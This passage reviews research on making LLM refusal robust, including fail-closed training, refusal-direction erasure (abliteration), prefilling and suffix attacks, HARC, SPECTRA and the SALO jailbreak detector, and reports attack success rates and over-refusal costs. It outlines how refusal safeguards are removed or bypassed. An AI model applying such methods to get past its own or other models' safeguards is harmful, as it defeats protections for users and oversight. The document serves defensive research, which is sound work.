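Refusal can also be concentrated in the first few words of the reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025). They call this shallow safety alignment. According to Park and Kim's *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* (2026), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, and that forcing a reply to open with a refusal strongly suppresses harmful text after it.

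Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 99 percent of harmful requests and gives harmful help on 90 percent of the rest. It then helps with 0.9 percent of all harmful requests. If fine-tuning cuts refusal openings to 50 percent and changes nothing else, the model helps with 45 percent.

### Interrupting a reply after it has begun

Park and Kim tested whether the problem is limited to the opening of a reply. They let Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B begin a reply, inserted either a short sentence announcing harmful guidance or a short refusal at a chosen point, and let the model continue. The two insertions shifted the rest of the reply in opposite directions. The effect was strongest near the start but persisted throughout the reply, even when the model had already begun to refuse.

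They also measured how closely the model's last-layer state matched a refusal direction just before the interruption. Most states matched it closely, but the inserted harmful sentence still often succeeded. In Mistral, it succeeded most often where the match was closest. The match may have predicted success poorly partly because most states fell in a similar range, which left little variation to predict from. The last-layer state also mainly determines the next token, which the inserted sentence replaces. The result is therefore weak evidence about refusal signals in the middle layers, but it is a good reason not to judge a defence by how closely the last-layer state matches a refusal direction.

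Park and Kim trained the model against interruptions using pairs of replies. In each bad reply, the model began to refuse, but the harmful sentence interrupted the refusal and the model went on to give harmful help. In each good reply, the model began to comply, but a refusal interrupted it and the model continued safely. Preference training made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. They then repeated the process with new replies from the updated model.

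The next table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received replies Llama Guard judged harmful.

| Model | No interruption | Interrupted, before training | Interrupted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 89.7% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5% | 82.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.0% | 87.7% | 5.2% |

The rates also stayed at or below 5 percent on HarmBench, which the training did not use. But the interruptions in the test were the same kind as in training, so the table doesn't show how the models would handle an attacker who designed new ones to get past the defence. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states and teaches it to resist, also worked, bringing Llama's rate on AdvBench down to 0.0 percent.

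### Fail-closed alignment, step by step

Engineers call a lock fail-open if it unlocks when the power goes out, and fail-closed if it stays shut. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe ordinary refusal as fail-open. A model may have several refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, but losing one is often enough to make it answer harmful requests. Their training method tries to give the model other ways to refuse, in three steps:

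1. Find a direction that stops the model from refusing when erased and makes it refuse when added. The search uses Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method and keeps only directions that are not combinations of earlier ones.
2. Erase this direction and all the earlier ones from every layer and token position while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests anyway, then return to the first step.

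After $k$ rounds, the erasure is

$$x' = x - Q_k Q_k^{\top} x$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that cover all $k$ directions. Suppose the state is (3, 4, 2) and the first two rounds found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The erasure leaves (0, 0, 2), so in the next round the model has to learn to refuse using only the third entry. Real states have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room.

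Each round also trains the model on harmless requests, without any erasure, and penalises it for answering differently from the original model. When Coalson and Hong raised the weight of this part of the training from zero to twice the normal setting on Gemma 2 2B, the share of harmless requests the model answered rose from 40.8 to 94.5 percent, while attack success rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 percent.

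They ran ten rounds on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 14B, and kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of harmful prompts.

### Whether the new directions work independently

Coalson and Hong added each of the ten directions, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B while it read harmless instructions. Five made the model answer fewer than 80 percent of the instructions, and three made it answer fewer than 10 percent. Some directions can therefore cause refusal by themselves while the rest of the network runs normally.

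Second, they erased the directions cumulatively while the model read harmful requests. With all ten erased, only 1 percent of the replies were harmful. For comparison, they trained another model by erasing only the newest direction in each round. It also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but erasing all of them raised the share of harmful replies to 97 percent. As with attention heads, testing whether the model has a backup requires removing the directions together.

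The 1 percent result can also be read less favourably, because the model had trained under almost the same condition, though on different prompts. If it still refuses without the ten directions, it must be using something outside them, which Coalson and Hong did not identify. The last five directions were nearly inactive on harmful prompts, and they suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot find. It is therefore unclear whether the model has ten backups for refusal or has moved refusal outside the ten directions.

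They also measured the directions under jailbreaks and concluded that no attack suppressed all of them at once. Each of the first five directions weakened by 10 to 58 percent, depending on the attack and the direction, but none disappeared, so enough of the combined signal may have remained for the model to refuse.

A test is more convincing when it uses a change that was not part of the training. Coalson and Hong used Wei and colleagues' general approach to find components that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary text, and removed them. Three of four unmodified models refused at most 15 percent of harmful requests after losing less than 8 percent of their ordinary accuracy. The fail-closed models lost about 19 percent before any of them refused that few, so their refusal had become harder to separate from general ability.

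### Attack results and costs

The next table averages Coalson and Hong's results over the five models. The jailbreak column covers six kinds of attack. The erasure column covers four of the models and two ways of finding a refusal direction. The researchers appear to have recomputed the direction for each trained model. "Recovery examples", a remedy for shallow safety, are replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The next two rows show adversarial training methods that disturb the token vectors or the internal states.

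| Added training | Harmful replies, jailbreaks | Harmful replies, direction erased | Refuses harmless, XSTest | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 7.6% | 63.4% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 12.1% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| Disturbed token vectors | 4.5% | 5.4% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Disturbed internal states | 2.1% | 22.4% | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| One direction removed at random places | 3.3% | 11.8% | 40.4% | 62.8% |
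| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 62.9% |

Fail-closed training did best overall, but on jailbreaks its lead over disturbing the internal states was within the margin of error. Disturbing the internal states protected well against jailbreaks but protected less against erasure than any other defence, so resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Disturbing only the token vectors protected well against erasure, although that training never involved the refusal direction. However, the resulting models also refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests.

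Some fail-closed models also refused more harmless requests than before. The refusal rate on XSTest rose from 28 to 54 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 0 to 24 percent in Gemma 2 9B, but fell from 6 to 4 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B. These rates come from only 50 prompts. Training had included 200 other XSTest prompts, so the models may refuse unfamiliar borderline requests more often than these figures suggest. None of the models refused more than 4 percent of everyday instructions.

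Three of the six attacks searched for prompts that worked against the trained model. This makes them stronger than fixed prompts, but they were standard attacks and were not also designed to suppress several refusal directions at once. Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful replies to 21.5 percent of prompts whose words were in reverse order.

The same attack gives good evidence that a concentrated refusal signal matters in normal use. In a Gemma 2 9B model trained on recovery examples, word reversal reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4 percent, and 82 percent of replies were harmful. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction during the run, no replies were harmful. When they added a random vector of the same length instead, 80 percent still were.

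In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Fail-closed training lowered the average rate of harmful replies to this attack from 49.6 to 21.7 percent across the five models. The two Gemma models and Qwen stayed at or below 5.5 percent, but Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 83.5 to 87.5 percent of requests. Llama 3 8B had kept refusing with ten directions erased, so its refusal no longer depended on those directions, but it still depended heavily on how the reply began.

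Coalson and Hong later applied the method to Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model. The average success rate of the six jailbreaks fell from 46.0 to 1.9 percent, and the model answered all 50 XSTest prompts. They did not test reasoning models.

### Training against the loss of one direction

Fail-closed training extends an idea from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to refuse harmful requests while one refusal direction was missing. Yu, Do and colleagues recomputed the direction every four training steps from small samples of harmful and harmless instructions to keep it current as the model changed. They compared the result with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with three other kinds of adversarial training. Coalson and Hong left refusal feature adversarial training out of their own comparison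 because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

The method in the "random places" row comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They computed one refusal direction before training, then erased it at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training. They also trained the model on prefilled replies. They kept the direction fixed because, when they tried updating it during training, it became unstable and often failed the basic tests of causing refusal when added and stopping it when erased.

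Removing a fixed direction during training is simpler, but the model can learn to refuse along a new one that training never removes. Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama 3 8B are consistent with this concern. After Xie and colleagues' training, erasing a difference-in-means direction made 16 percent of replies harmful, and erasing an optimised direction made 37.5 percent harmful. In the fail-closed version of the same model, the figures were 0 and 17 percent. Both methods did far better than the unmodified model, which gave harmful replies 92 and 93 percent of the time, but neither fully protected against the optimised direction.

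### Making the direction harder to find

Another approach, described in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), changes the refusals themselves. Abliteration is an informal name for editing a model's weights to erase a refusal direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals are easy to erase because they are short and alike. They trained models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a brief ethical reason.

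| Model after this training | Refusal, before and after erasure | MMLU exam, before and after erasure | Perplexity, before and after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0%, 92.7% | 46.4, 41.8 | 16.7, 20.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100.0%, 90.9% | 65.0, 64.5 | 23.7, 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100.0%, 96.7% | 59.6, 54.4 | 26.7, 49.5 |

Refusal survived well, but the training may have made the refusal direction harder to find rather than made refusal more robust. Researchers usually look for the direction at the end of the prompt, where a model that opens with a neutral overview may not yet be preparing a refusal. The average activations on harmful and harmless prompts would then differ for other reasons, such as topic. The rise in perplexity fits this explanation, especially in the smallest model, because erasing the direction now does more damage to ordinary text. Searching later in the reply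 might find a more effective direction.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make the direction hard to find on purpose. Their training brings harmful and harmless prompts closer together along the difference-in-means direction, while it teaches the model to keep refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. If $p$ is a prompt's position along that direction, the training reduces

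$$d = \frac{(\text{mean of } p \text{ for harmful} - \text{mean of } p \text{ for harmless})^2}{\text{variance for harmful} + \text{variance for harmless}}$$

If the two groups have means of 6 and 2 and variances of 1, $d$ is 16 / 2 = 8. If training moves the means to 4.5 and 3.5, $d$ falls to 0.5, and the groups mostly overlap. The training recomputes the direction constantly and concentrates on the prompts that are easiest to tell apart. To refuse harmful requests selectively, the model must still distinguish them in some other way.

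Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences, including Yu and colleagues' method, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edited the weights and one used prefilling. The attacker could study the finished model with different prompts and choose the layer and strength that worked best while keeping the text coherent. This is a more demanding test than erasing one direction chosen in advance. Brugere and colleagues criticise earlier work on erasure for testing each defence against at most one erasure attack, although Coalson and Hong used two ways of finding the direction.

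INSEP had the best average across the eight models on a combined score of harm, coherence, directness, unnecessary refusal and general knowledge. The researchers designed both this score and one of the defences, and the ranking depends partly on how they combined the measures. Independent tests are needed, particularly since *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that newer open models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors.

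### Tying refusal to harm recognition

Fail-closed training is meant to make refusal depend on more signals. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to connect refusal more closely to harm recognition. The paper first compares three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. Role-play prompts left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed the refusal signal, while prompts rewritten by another language model did the reverse. Requests hidden in computer code suppressed both.

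The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing the harmful reply, although only moderately for requests hidden in code. The refusal signal often returned too, but apparently too late to change the reply. As in Park and Kim's experiments, the model could comply even when its refusal direction was active.

HARC therefore trains both signals, at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For a harmful prompt, the training reduces

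$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ are the cosines between the state and the two directions, and $m$ is the target. If $m$ is 0.5 and the cosines are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the training pushes positive values of both signals down towards zero.

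The formula treats the two signals separately, so it doesn't directly make one cause the other. Chua and colleagues say the coupling arises indirectly during training. They found the two directions became much more similar in the trained layers. On average over four jailbreaks, attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests.

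These tests covered only attacks through the prompt. Chua and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who change the weights, and the method could even help such attackers. If the harmfulness and refusal signals point in nearly the same direction, erasing that direction might remove much of both. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a defence against jailbreaks will also survive changes to the computation.

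### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

None of these results shows whether the new refusals would survive further fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues and Chua and colleagues leave that threat out, and Coalson and Hong report no test of it. Chhabra and colleagues assume that fine-tuning removes refusals and try to restore them afterwards with SPECTRA, a method that needs no further training.

SPECTRA takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and edits one layer of the fine-tuned model. If $h$ is the output of that layer's attention or MLP part, the edited output is

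$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. The edit adds refusal signal in proportion to how much is already present. If $r^{\top}\Pi h$ is 2 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one, the edit adds twenty times as much for the harmful request. Because SPECTRA only amplifies the existing signal, it can't restore one that fine-tuning has removed completely.

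The researchers tested it on five models that others had already fine-tuned. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past refusal.

| Fine-tuned model | Adversarial suffix, before and after repair | Harmful requests in the model's field, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31%, 6% | 28.8%, 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66%, 43% | 17.0%, 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62%, 47% | 8.5%, 7.1% |
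| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36%, 0% | 20.0%, 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66%, 1% | 71.8%, 7.0% |

The repair worked much better on Gemma than on Llama, and a few results did not improve. After the repair, one automated jailbreak succeeded 10 percent of the time on the Gemma finance model, up from 8 percent. That model also lost 5 points on one reading test. The three Llama models already refused every plain AdvBench request, so most of their weakness appeared only under attack. The table omits the original chat models, so it doesn't show how much of each weakness came from fine-tuning.

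SPECTRA raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 94 points for a method that simply adds a refusal vector. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which rarely resemble harmful ones. The attacks included automated searches for successful prompts, but none was designed around SPECTRA, and Chhabra and colleagues expect that an adaptive attacker could get around it. Because SPECTRA strengthens refusal along one known direction, it probably offers little protection against someone who erases that direction.

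### Detecting refusal signals earlier in the prompt

A developer can also use a model's internal refusal signals to block a reply, even if the model would answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this, called SALO, in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. SALO is a separate safety filter, so it does not change the model's learned refusal.

To find where the signal forms, they paired harmful questions with harmless ones that differed in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied internal states from the harmful run into the harmless run and checked whether the model refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, just after it. The signal weakened towards the end of the prompt, where detectors often measure it. These tests show that the copied states can trigger refusal, but they don't show that the model needs those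 states to refuse.

This pattern suggests why an adversarial suffix may suppress a refusal without hiding the request. Later tokens cannot affect the states computed for earlier ones, so a suffix can change the state at the end of the prompt but not the states for the request. SALO scans small patches of neighbouring layers and tokens and keeps the strongest responses. When Hu and colleagues averaged the responses instead, detection of one kind of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 percent to zero.

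The detector was trained on about 5,500 prompts, with known jailbreaks removed. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. The next table compares it with a simple linear probe. "Natural-sounding" jailbreaks are prompts generated by an automated search to read like normal text.

| Model and detector | Plain requests | Prefilled reply | Adversarial suffix | Natural-sounding jailbreak |
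|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, linear probe | 99.0% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B, linear probe | 98.7% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

SALO's advantage was large on Mistral but small on Qwen. Its success against prefilling is unsurprising, because the attacker adds words to the reply and leaves the harmful prompt unchanged. The natural-sounding jailbreaks are a harder test because they can place new text before the request and so change how the model processes the request.

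Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector and optimised suffixes to lower its score. SALO caught 84.3 percent of these prompts, and the attack produced harmful help only 7 percent of the time. Many of the prompts that escaped detection had lost their original meaning. But the attacker's objective gave more weight to escaping detection than to getting a harmful answer, and a different balance might have worked better. The test also used only a subset of prompts.

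The detector depends on the model recognising harm, so it may miss an encoded request that the model can't decipher. It also needs access to the model's internal states, so only providers and others who run the model can use it.
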